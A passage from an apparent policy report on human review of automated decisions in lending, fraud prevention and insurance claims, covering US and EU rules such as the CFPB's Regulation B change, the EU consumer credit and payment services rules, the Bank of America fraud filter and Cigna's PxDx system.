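No federal rule required Earnest to have underwriters. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists notices of refusal and how lenders evaluate applications among Regulation B's topics, but not human review. A lender can refuse an applicant automatically and has to give her only the reasons described earlier. The law against discrimination, which the CFPB narrowed in April 2026, limits both its automated and its human decisions.

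Until 21 July, Regulation B recognised disparate impact. A practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Suppose underwriters review 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar scores, and approve 600 and 450 respectively. Under the old test, the lender might have had to justify the procedure behind the gap even if no underwriter meant to discriminate. The amended rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for this test, so someone challenging the lender under the rule now has to show intent. The rule still applies when a lender deliberately uses neutral criteria as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

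Intent is especially hard to prove for discretionary decisions, because an underwriter can always cite something in the file to justify the decision. Comparing approval rates often provided the best evidence available, so the change weakens the check on human review at least as much as the check on models.

The CFPB argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't support disparate-impact claims and that the fear of them deters lenders from trying new policies. Mondaq reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal and changed little. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center, responds that for 50 years regulators had read the law as allowing such claims. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows them. The National Fair Housing Alliance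 has sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the rule, but has not asked the court to pause it in the meantime.

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate federal law. For other loans, much depends on the state. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May. Massachusetts had already relied on its consumer protection law, as well as ECOA, in the Earnest case. After that case settled, the lawyers Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Disparate Impact Lives* that states can also enforce some federal lending laws, though a disparate-impact claim under ECOA would now require a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

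A lender that operates nationally therefore gains less from the federal change than it might seem. It still has to compare its underwriters' decisions between groups in some states, and there would be little point in keeping a separate review procedure for the others.

### The EU's right to a review

EU law, unlike US federal law, gives credit applicants a right to have a person review the decision. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

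The word "involves" makes the directive's right to review broader than the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to solely automated decisions. Suppose a bank's traffic-light system automatically refuses 200 applicants marked red and sends 100 marked yellow to analysts, who refuse 40. Article 22 plainly covers the 200. It covers the other 40 only if the analysts had no meaningful part in the decision, or if they relied so heavily on an outside score that the SCHUFA judgment applies. Under the directive, all 240 can ask for a review, regardless of how much the analysts contributed.

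A borrower who gets a smaller loan than she wanted can also use the right to human review, because it is not limited to refusals. When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant without delay, say that it used automated processing, explain how to contest the decision and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different person to carry it out, so an analyst who refused a yellow case could apparently confirm her own refusal.

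The directive also limits what a sympathetic reviewer can approve. It allows a loan only if the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, and it requires lenders to verify the borrower's financial information appropriately. A lender can't later cancel the loan because it did the assessment badly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. A mistaken approval on review is therefore harder to undo, which gives the lender a stronger reason to check unverified income before approving the loan.

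The directive also covers very small loans. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains that the directive removes the old €200 minimum, which brings in many "buy now, pay later" plans. If a shopper wants to defer €60 and the lender would earn €2, a €5 review would cost more than the loan earns. The lender still has to offer one, although most shoppers will have paid another way by the time an answer arrives.

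### How four countries have implemented it

A directive takes effect for private lenders through national law, and the countries have placed the right to review in different kinds of legislation.

| Country | Law containing the right | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Section 30(6) of the Federal Data Protection Act | Applies since 20 November |
| Austria | Section 17(5) of the Consumer Credit Act 2026 | Applies since 20 November |
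| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 571 of 2026 | Applies since 20 November |
| Netherlands | An implementation act still before parliament | Late |

Austria's version follows the directive closely, with the same explanation, chance to respond and review, according to the law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' summary in *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). Legal 500 describes the Irish right more loosely, as a chance to request human intervention "in certain circumstances". This phrase probably refers to the use of automated processing, not to an extra Irish restriction.

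The German law also changes how lenders assess applicants and pay their staff, according to the business site Mittelstandcafe (2026). Lenders could previously make an ordinary consumer loan if they had no serious doubts about the borrower, but now they must find that the borrower will probably repay, as the directive requires. If a credit agency's report leads to a refusal, the lender must name the database and the kinds of data it consulted. Lenders also may not tie credit assessors' pay to the number or share of applications they approve. The US car-loan experiment suggests that this pay rule could improve human decisions more than many rules about the review itself, since the underwriters in that experiment did worst where winning business mattered most.

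The Netherlands missed the deadline. Its lower house passed the bill on 6 October, but Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) gives 17 December as the earliest expected publication date. The law firm expects the Dutch regulator to be lenient during the first half-year. In the meantime, a Dutch applicant whom an analyst refused after a yellow light may have no right to a review, because Article 22 might not cover her. Other countries may also be late.

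### SCHUFA's new score

German applicants who want to contest a refusal can now see more of how they were scored. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a scoring method that used about 250 pieces of data with one that uses 12, according to Mondaq. The 12 include missed payments, the age of the oldest credit account and the number of recent credit enquiries. The new score runs from 0 to 999 points, and SCHUFA has published enough about the criteria for people to recalculate their own. A free online account shows people their data and the same score that businesses see, whereas SCHUFA used to give consumers a different score from the one lenders relied on.

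A reviewer can use the points to work out how much a mistake affects a score. An applicant with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. If she has just resolved a problem, she gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. So if SCHUFA records another person's just-settled debt on her file, she loses 164 points at first and is still 112 short two years later. A reviewer who knows the bank's cut-off can tell whether removing the entry would change the result. While a payment problem remains unresolved, SCHUFA calculates no score, so the bank must either refuse the application or rely on other evidence.

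SCHUFA also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so people no longer lose points for comparing offers. Using 12 criteria instead of 250 could make the score less accurate and put more applicants on the wrong side of a bank's thresholds. It remains unclear whether making the score easier to contest justifies this risk.

One of the 12 criteria in SCHUFA's scoring method is the consumer's age. According to Mittelstandcafe's summary of the new German data protection rules, such scores may not use age, sex, name, address or bank account transactions. If that summary is right and no exception applies, SCHUFA would have to change a method that was eight months old when the rules took effect.

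A bank also can't base its whole assessment on the score, because the directive forbids it to rely exclusively on credit history. It has to consider income, expenses and other circumstances as well, and its traffic light may combine them in ways it doesn't publish. An applicant who can recalculate her SCHUFA score exactly may therefore still need the bank's explanation to learn why her light was red.

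## Human review of suspected fraud

Payments leave far less time for human review than loan applications do. If a bank lets a fraudulent transfer through, the thief may move the money on within minutes, and if it stops a genuine one, the customer notices at once. Banks therefore usually act on an alert first, and a person may or may not review it afterwards.

### What a bank does when nobody has time to look

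Bank transfers used to allow more time for review than card payments, but an EU instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds. Instant payments made up roughly 30% of EU credit transfer volume in 2025, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a report on an industry webinar. When a model flags an instant payment, the bank can ask the customer to confirm it, hold the money temporarily, or block the payment and investigate later.

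Asking the customer to confirm a payment works well against a thief who has the customer's card number but not their phone. For many payments, EU law requires "strong customer authentication", which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Card payments with this check had around half the fraud rate of those without it. The two groups contain different kinds of payment, though, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

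Asking customers to confirm a payment works badly against authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives the customer into sending the money. According to The Paypers, this accounts for around 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers. A customer who believes she is paying her builder will confirm the payment. The bank would learn more by asking where she got the account details, or whether anyone has told her what to say if the bank calls.

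A hold gives an analyst time to make that call and the customer time to have doubts. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank hold a transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

Some holds apply automatically, without an analyst's decision. The EU is replacing its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation, and the compromise text circulated by the Council of the EU (2026) in April contains two such holds. If a customer raises her spending limit remotely, the new limit takes effect after four hours. The same delay applies when she activates the bank's app on another phone. She can opt out, but the opt-out also takes effect only after four hours. A fraudster who has her on the phone would therefore have to keep her convinced for that long.

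### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the genuine transfers.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts, or 7.4%, are frauds. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but legitimate cases outnumber frauds 999 to 1.

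Even if the model flagged every fraud, the share of alerts that are frauds would rise only to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share to 13.8%, and the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of all alerts to be frauds. The share also depends on how common fraud is. If fraud occurred at the rate of accepted fraud complaints on Brazil's Pix system, 0.0056%, fewer than one alert in 200 would be a fraud.

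At five minutes each, the 1,079 alerts would take about 90 hours a day, or the work of 13 analysts. A £500 transfer with a 7.4% chance of fraud falls inside the review band worked out earlier, so the bank would like a person to review it. The bank can avoid most of this work by first asking customers to confirm their transfers. Suppose 95% of honest customers confirm within minutes and thieves can't. That leaves 80 frauds and 50 genuine transfers, so 62% of the remaining alerts are frauds, and two analysts can review all of the remaining alerts.

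Suppose that 56 of the 80 frauds are scams, in line with the 70% figure, and the victims confirm their payments too. If the bank takes their word, it releases all 56. Its analysts then see only 74 alerts, about a third of them frauds, so their queue looks manageable even though most of the fraud the model caught has gone through. The bank can avoid this by requiring more than a simple "yes" to release transfers that look like scams, such as a large first payment to a new account.

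Selective labels make false positives hard to count at the checkout, because a shopper who pays with another card after a wrongful decline has little reason to report it. There is more evidence of wrongly frozen accounts because customers complain about them.

### Declined payments and frozen accounts

When an issuer declines a card, most of the harm is immediate. The shopper pays another way or goes without, and an analyst who opens the case the next morning can only make sure the card works again. An account freeze does more harm each day it lasts, because the customer can't access her salary or pay her rent.

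The Irish Times' *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (2026) describes the case of Ian, who uses the payment app Revolut as his main bank. In autumn 2026 Revolut withheld his salary, which the same employer had paid into his account every month for years. He sent the contract and payslip Revolut asked for, and understood from its terms that the check should take no more than three hours. Revolut blamed, in turn, a technical glitch, a security check, a failure to pass on an automated approval, and a security check again. By day 20 he still had no salary, he had taken money out of savings, and his mortgage payment was falling due.

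*Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports another case, in which a "routine security review" at Revolut cut off a couple in Oxfordshire from a £37,000 house deposit. The wife's account remained suspended for nearly three weeks. These individual complaints don't show how often freezes go wrong. But if the explanation about the approval was correct, Ian's case had already passed the check, and he needed someone with the authority to release the money.

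Suppose a freeze costs an honest customer £20 a day and, as with the alerts above, 7.4% of frozen accounts are fraudulent. Each extra day costs customers an average of £18.52 per frozen account. A £5 review on the first day instead of the twentieth saves an honest customer £380. If a declined payment cost a shopper £20, the same review saves her nothing, because she has already borne the loss. The daily cost of a freeze probably also rises as savings run out and bills fall due.

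A bank loses little by delaying its review of a frozen account, because nobody can steal from the account while it stays frozen. If the bank ranks cases by the fraud losses that a review prevents, frozen accounts will go to the bottom of the list. To correct this, it would have to add the customer's daily loss from the freeze to the value of each review, or set a deadline for the review.

The bank has good reason to be cautious. The account may belong to a mule, someone who passes on stolen money for criminals, and if the bank releases the money by mistake, it could be gone before the victims can recover any of it. But the bank can limit access without blocking it completely. It could let Ian spend a salary from a known employer while it holds an unexplained payment from a stranger, or let him pay his existing mortgage but no new recipients.

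UK complaint figures give a rough idea of the scale. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* records 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26 and 8,900 about electronic money, the category for many payment apps. Both totals are slightly lower than the year before, and both include many problems besides freezes. An undated press report, Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*, gives almost 3,900 complaints specifically about account closures in an earlier year, with 36% of rulings in the customer's favour. People with strong cases may be more likely to persist, so the share of all closures that were wrong could be much lower than 36%.

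### Who pays while the bank investigates

Liability rules determine how much a missed fraud costs the bank, which in turn determines how many payments it stops. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. For the £500 transfer in the earlier example, the sending bank's share is £250. If a wrong refusal costs £50, the bank's threshold for automatic refusal is a fraud probability of 50/300, or 16.7%, compared with 9.1% if it paid the whole loss.

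The split may still be sensible, because it gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraud too. That bank might know the account is a week old and has just received money from six strangers, which the sending bank can't see. Disputes over such cases are common. MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* reports that around 20,000 of the UK's fraud and scam complaints that year came from people who had authorised the payment.

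EU customers bear more of the loss. Fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.5 billion in 2024, and customers bore around 85% of the losses, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank cited by The Paypers. A bank that expected to pay only 15% of a £500 loss, or £75, would let through any transfer with less than a 40% chance of fraud.

The EU protects customers much better when someone else makes the payment without their consent. In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU announced its judgment in the case of a Polish bank customer who was selling something online (*Payment services*, 2026). A fake buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the fraudster took about €700. The bank refused to refund her, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The Court held that the bank must refund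 the customer first, by the end of the next business day, and can then try to recover the money from her by proving gross negligence. The bank can delay the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

Whether the bank has to pay before it investigates matters as much as the final result. If it does, a slow investigation costs the bank money; otherwise, the customer is without the money until the investigation ends.

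The new Payment Services Regulation would partly reverse this. Under the April text, a bank with objective grounds to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. But it would have to ask the customer what happened and consider her answer before concluding that she was at fault, and it couldn't treat her silence as proof.

The regulation would also entitle customers to a full refund if they are deceived by someone posing as their bank and promptly tell the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that the bank would have to prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Victims of investment and romance scams would not get this refund, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Banks would therefore have a stronger financial reason to stop bank impersonation scams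 than investment or romance scams, even when the victims lose the same amount.

The regulation isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic committee has since backed it by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. The Paypers expects the main refund rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the regulation is published early in 2027.

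Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, gives a bank ten business days to investigate a payment that a customer reports as unauthorised. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer's account within that time. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for some payments, including debit card purchases in shops. People who were tricked into sending money themselves usually fall outside these protections.

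| Rule | Payments covered | Who is without the money during the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU law | Unauthorised | The bank, unless it reports grounds to suspect the customer of fraud |
| Planned EU regulation | Unauthorised | The bank, or the customer for up to 15 business days if the bank has grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence |
| Planned EU regulation | Scams by someone posing as the customer's bank | The customer, for up to 15 business days after she provides the police report |
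| US Regulation E | Unauthorised | The customer for up to ten business days, then the bank |

A bank that has to bear the whole loss from fraud will stop more payments, and most of the additional ones will be genuine. The EU text tries to limit this for receiving banks. A bank may return an incoming payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect it, but is required to return it only if there is "strong, consistent and undisputed evidence" with no plausible innocent explanation. The stated aim is to avoid excessive "de-risking", the practice of turning away customers who look risky. When the evidence falls between those two standards, the bank has to use its judgement, and a reviewer could be most useful in these cases.

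### How Bank of America automated its investigations

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 US states. When cardholders reported payments they hadn't made, the bank's staff might compare the payment's location with the cardholder's home, watch cash machine footage or call the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020. On 28 September, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank began running them through an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and generally froze the account.

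By reporting the theft, the cardholder was asking the bank to review payments it had let through, but the bank automated its answer. People who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money and then access to the rest of their benefits. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

By June 2021, the bank had used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from people whom the CFPB counts as wrongly treated. The count doesn't measure the filter's overall accuracy, because it leaves out the fraudulent reports that the filter stopped. The bank knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

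A rough calculation makes this hard to accept. The 188,000 reports arrived at an average of about 5,200 a week. If each took half an hour to investigate, that would be full-time work for 75 people and, at $50 an hour, would have cost $4.7 million in total. The filter must have flagged other reports too, and the surge was uneven, but even ten times as many reports would have cost $47 million to investigate.

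Until March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians who wanted their accounts back to the state's benefits agency to prove their identity again. In July 2020, that agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Some people waited months, and some were evicted or had their cars repossessed as a result.

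From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked the cards instead of freezing the accounts. A blocked card couldn't make payments either, but its owner could unblock it by proving her identity directly to the bank. The filter still made the same kind of mistakes, but customers had a shorter way to correct them.

In July 2022 the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB and, according to JD Supra, another $125 million to the OCC, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated that compensation to customers would add hundreds of millions of dollars. The CFPB's order bars the bank from rejecting a benefit cardholder's report, or freezing her account, solely because of an automated filter. Having a person click "confirm" might be enough to meet that requirement, but the bank must also reasonably consider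 all the relevant information when it investigates a report.

### Which fraud decisions need a person in Europe

The EU's AI Act would not have required oversight of such a filter, because its high-risk list exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Under the Act's introductory text, systems should not count as high-risk if EU law provides for their use in detecting fraud in financial services. The exemption makes some sense because payment law calls for banks to monitor for fraud. Under the planned payment regulation, a bank that fails to monitor would have to refund the customer in full.

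The exception is easier to defend for a declined purchase than for a frozen account, since a person who can't get to her wages may be worse off than one whose loan application fails. The speed of payments doesn't justify the exception either, because the Act's oversight duties don't require a person to judge each case.

Payments Intelligence's *AI, data, and digital innovation*, an industry briefing, warns that the UK's data protection safeguards for solely automated decisions can cover fraud blocks. They apply only if the block has a legal or similarly significant effect. A freeze on someone's salary probably does, but a refused £90 purchase may not. The briefing advises firms to have a person review such decisions before they take effect. A firm can't do that for an instant payment, so it has to rely on review on request, but it could freeze money first and have a person decide within a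 day whether to continue the freeze.

The planned Payment Services Regulation comes close to requiring human review. A bank that blocks a card or another payment instrument would have to reassess its reasons within two business days and remove the block once they no longer hold. Customers who want a block lifted would also have free access to human support, at least during business hours. But the text doesn't require a person to do the reassessment, and the support staff may have no authority to remove the block. A bank might also argue that the rules cover only payment instruments, not a freeze on the account behind the card.

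The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more explicit about human involvement. Under *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), a firm can use automated systems to decide whether to take on or keep a customer, whether to carry out a one-off transaction, and whether to change how closely it checks a customer, but these decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The requirement covers acceptances as well as refusals. A bank whose model moves 10,000 customers between risk levels in a month might therefore need a person to be meaningfully involved in each of those decisions.

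The article does not explicitly require human review before a decision takes effect. Its stated purpose, to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, suggests that a person should review the decision before the customer loses her account. A bank could try to argue that a prompt review afterwards is enough.

The article's list of decisions does not include temporary freezes or refusals of a single payment by an existing customer. A bank would therefore need a person to close Ian's account, but perhaps not to withhold his salary for 20 days. A very long freeze might amount to refusing to maintain the relationship, but the article does not specify how long is too long.

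### Explaining a block without tipping off a suspect

Banks have to report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and EU law forbids them to tell the customer, because someone who learned of a report could empty other accounts or destroy evidence. The UK and the US have similar bans on "tipping off". The EU's anti-money-laundering rules give customers a right to have automated decisions explained and to challenge them, but make an exception for these reports.

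Keeping reports of suspected fraud secret makes honest customers harder to help, even those the bank hasn't reported. Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts and reports 100 of the owners. If it gives reasons to the other 900, the 100 who hear nothing can guess that they were reported. To keep the reports secret, the bank has to send all 1,000 the same vague message.

The planned Payment Services Regulation would require a bank to give specific reasons for blocking a card or other payment instrument unless another law forbids it. A customer who received no reasons could then suspect that such a law applied, so withholding them could reveal even more than it does now. A bank might respond by giving every affected customer a true but uninformative reason.

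The conflict is smaller with scams, where the person sending the money is usually the victim. An analyst can tell her that the transfer resembles a known investment scam, and the explanation may prevent the fraud. The April text follows this approach when a receiving bank refuses a suspicious instant transfer. The sender gets her money back and a message saying that fraud prevention measures stopped the payment, but the message must not disclose whether anyone has reported it.

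A bank that can't tell a customer its reasons can still give other useful information. It could tell every customer which documents to send, when a person will next review the case, how to request money for rent and where to complain. If every customer received the same list, it would not reveal that a report had been made. The ban on disclosing reports also doesn't justify a bank changing its explanation when the real cause is a software fault.

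An ombudsman who sees the confidential file can sometimes check the bank's reasons on the customer's behalf, but rarely in time. In April to June 2026, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51% of cases within three months of starting to investigate. Mondaq's *FSPO Publishes Overview Of Complaints Made In 2025* reports that complaints in the Irish ombudsman's dispute resolution service took an average of 8.3 months. At £20 a day, a freeze that long would cost about £5,000. A second analyst at the bank, who was not involved in the original decision, could read the same file within two days and release the money without telling the customer what was in it.

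## Human review of insurance claims

A bank that suspects fraud often blocks a payment before investigating. Insurers, by contrast, usually use software to pay small, clear claims at once and to send large, doubtful or suspicious ones to a claims handler, called an adjuster in the US, who decides whether to refuse them. At US health insurers, however, software also plays a part in refusals, and most of the new laws and lawsuits about automated claims concern these insurers.

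### Which claims software can pay

Suppose the woman who reversed into a bollard sends her insurer a garage's estimate of £900. Her excess is £250, so the insurer would pay £650. Before paying automatically, it could run four tests.

| Signal | Pay automatically | Send to a handler |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage match | The policy was in force and names her as a driver | She bought the policy two days before the accident |
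| Amount | £650, under the insurer's limit of £1,000 | £4,000 |
| Damage estimate | A model puts the repair at £850 from the photographs | The model puts it at £400 |
| Fraud score | 2% | 30% |

A claim goes to a handler if it fails any of the four tests. If each test passes 90% of valid claims, and the failures are unrelated, only 66% of valid claims pass all four. If the insurer keeps adding tests like these, most customers with valid claims will soon have to wait for a handler.

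The failed test also shows the handler where to start. If the garage's estimate is £500 above the model's, the handler has to decide how much to pay and can send an engineer. A visit costs £120, so it is worthwhile if there is a 40% chance of cutting the bill by £500, which saves £200 on average.

A fixed limit is easy to exploit once people learn it. A dishonest garage, for example, can bill £950 for a minor scratch. The insurer can discourage this by sending a random sample of small claims to a handler, whatever their scores.

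### Overpayment, delay and wrongful refusal

If software can only pay a claim or refer it, the insurer automatically pays claims below a certain level of risk and sends the rest to a handler, so the review band has no upper limit.

Suppose a review costs £40 and a wrong refusal costs the insurer £500 in complaints and lost business. As in the earlier examples, the handler catches 80% of invalid claims and passes 95% of valid ones. A review is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is invalid is above the threshold in the table. The last column also counts £60 of harm to an honest customer who spends three days without a car.

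| Claim | Insurer's costs only | Including the customer's delay |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 35.1% | 51.0% |
| £650 | 11.9% | 20.7% |
| £5,000 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| £20,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A fixed limit on the claim amount roughly approximates this calculation. It works well for very small claims, which are worth paying even when they look somewhat suspicious, and for very large ones, which nearly always deserve a review. For claims in between, the insurer does better if the limit depends on the fraud score.

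The law can make wrong refusals much more expensive. In most US states, a policyholder can sue for bad faith if the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing or delaying a claim, and a court may award far more than the claim was worth. If this raised the average cost of a wrong refusal from £500 to £5,000, the insurer should automatically pay a £5,000 claim if its risk is 6.8% or lower, because handlers make wrong refusals too. But the average depends on how many customers challenge a refusal. Wrong refusals cost less when the customers are members of employers' health plans, because federal law generally limits them to recovering the benefit they were owed.

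### Laws that require a person before a refusal

Most US laws that require pre-emptive review of claims apply to health insurance refusals on the ground that care is not medically necessary. They cover both claims for treatment already received and requests for prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment.

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or healthcare professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The law binds health care service plans, disability insurers (a category that includes some health insurers in California) and their contractors. According to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, it also covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people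 on low incomes, provided this doesn't put federal funding at risk.

According to the bill author's California Senate page, the duty covers delaying or modifying care as well as denying it. The clinician must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, so a dermatologist might not be qualified to refuse heart surgery. Software can still approve care by itself, which makes the law similar to the one-sided design in motor insurance.

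The law also sets deadlines of five business days for standard requests, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for reviews after treatment, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The Department of Managed Health Care audits denial rates, and regulators can fine insurers. A clinician with a long queue and a deadline can keep up by approving more requests or by reading less before refusing them. An audit of denial rates would reveal the extra approvals more easily than the hurried refusals.

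Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review a refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to the official summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

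An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's bill would have barred insurers from using artificial intelligence to deny a claim on medical grounds. The final wording may protect patients better, because an insurer could argue that a simple matching program isn't artificial intelligence, while the final phrase "any other source" covers the program, a contractor and a nurse's note. The law sets no minimum review time. A director working 1,700 hours a year on 100,000 refusals would have about a minute for each.

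Texas, Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws in 2025 that restrict health insurers' use of software to refuse care. Florida considered a broader bill, HB 527, that would have covered car and home insurance as well as health. It would have stopped insurers, health maintenance organisations and workers' compensation carriers from refusing or reducing a claim based solely on an automated system's output, according to *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, a Florida House of Representatives committee staff analysis.

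The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a reviewer with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, but not necessarily a clinician. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026), from a business lobby that opposed the bill, lists the reviewer's duties, including reviewing the claim independently, applying the policy's terms and confirming any AI recommendation. The refusal letter would have had to state that AI was not the only factor.

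The Florida House passed HB 527 on 5 March 2026, but the bill died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. The Florida Senate's *SB 202*, a companion bill, died the same day.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Who must act before a refusal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health plans, disability insurers and their contractors | A licensed clinician competent in the issue | In force since January 2025 |
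| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | The medical director, using independent judgement | In force since July 2026 |
| Florida HB 527 | Insurers of all kinds, health maintenance organisations and workers' compensation carriers | Anyone with authority to deny the claim | Died in March 2026 |

### What the clinician laws leave out

Insurers seldom cite medical necessity when they refuse claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health research organisation KFF, analyses plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Medical necessity made up 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing claims from providers in their networks. Administrative problems, such as duplicates and missing information, made up 25%, excluded services 13%, and a lack of prior authorization or referral 9%. Another 36% were listed as "other".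 These are percentages of reasons rather than claims, because insurers can give several reasons for refusing one claim.

The figures also vary widely. At Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, 97% of the reasons for denying claims concerned a missing prior authorization or referral. Arizona's law may therefore change few of that insurer's claim decisions, though the insurer's medical director must still review denials of prior authorization that are based on medical necessity.

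State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and KFF notes that these plans cover most insured Americans under 65. Medicare is the government's insurance mainly for people over 65, and federal law also overrides most state rules for its private version, Medicare Advantage. The government is testing more automation in traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, it has used technology including AI to help decide on prior authorization for some services in six states, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Arizona is one of the six.

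### Guidance from insurance supervisors

Outside health insurance, supervisors have relied mostly on guidance. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect only in states whose regulators adopt it. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply to decisions insurers make with AI, and calls for a written programme to govern, test and document their AI systems, including those they buy.

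Under the bulletin, the strictness of these controls should depend partly on how much people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore justify lighter controls by pointing to its handlers' involvement, even if they rarely disagree with the system. The NAIC has since developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to find out where an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks and what data it relies on. A group of states began piloting the tool in 2026.

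In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include motor claims systems. EIOPA expects human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, along with fairness, good data, records and explanations.

Neither the NAIC nor EIOPA requires a person to judge each refusal, but the Florida bill would have required this for ordinary property and motor claims.

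### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't one that Cigna accepts for that procedure, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a doctor signs off on the refusal. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

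At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. At $150 an hour, each five-minute review would cost $12.50, which is a lot for a cheap blood test. For the same reason, a motor insurer pays claims that aren't worth a handler's time, whereas PxDx, as ProPublica described it, refuses them.

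Cigna has disputed the account. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and helps it pay doctors faster. It also says PxDx refusals don't deny anyone care because the patient has already had the treatment, though the patient may still have to pay the bill.

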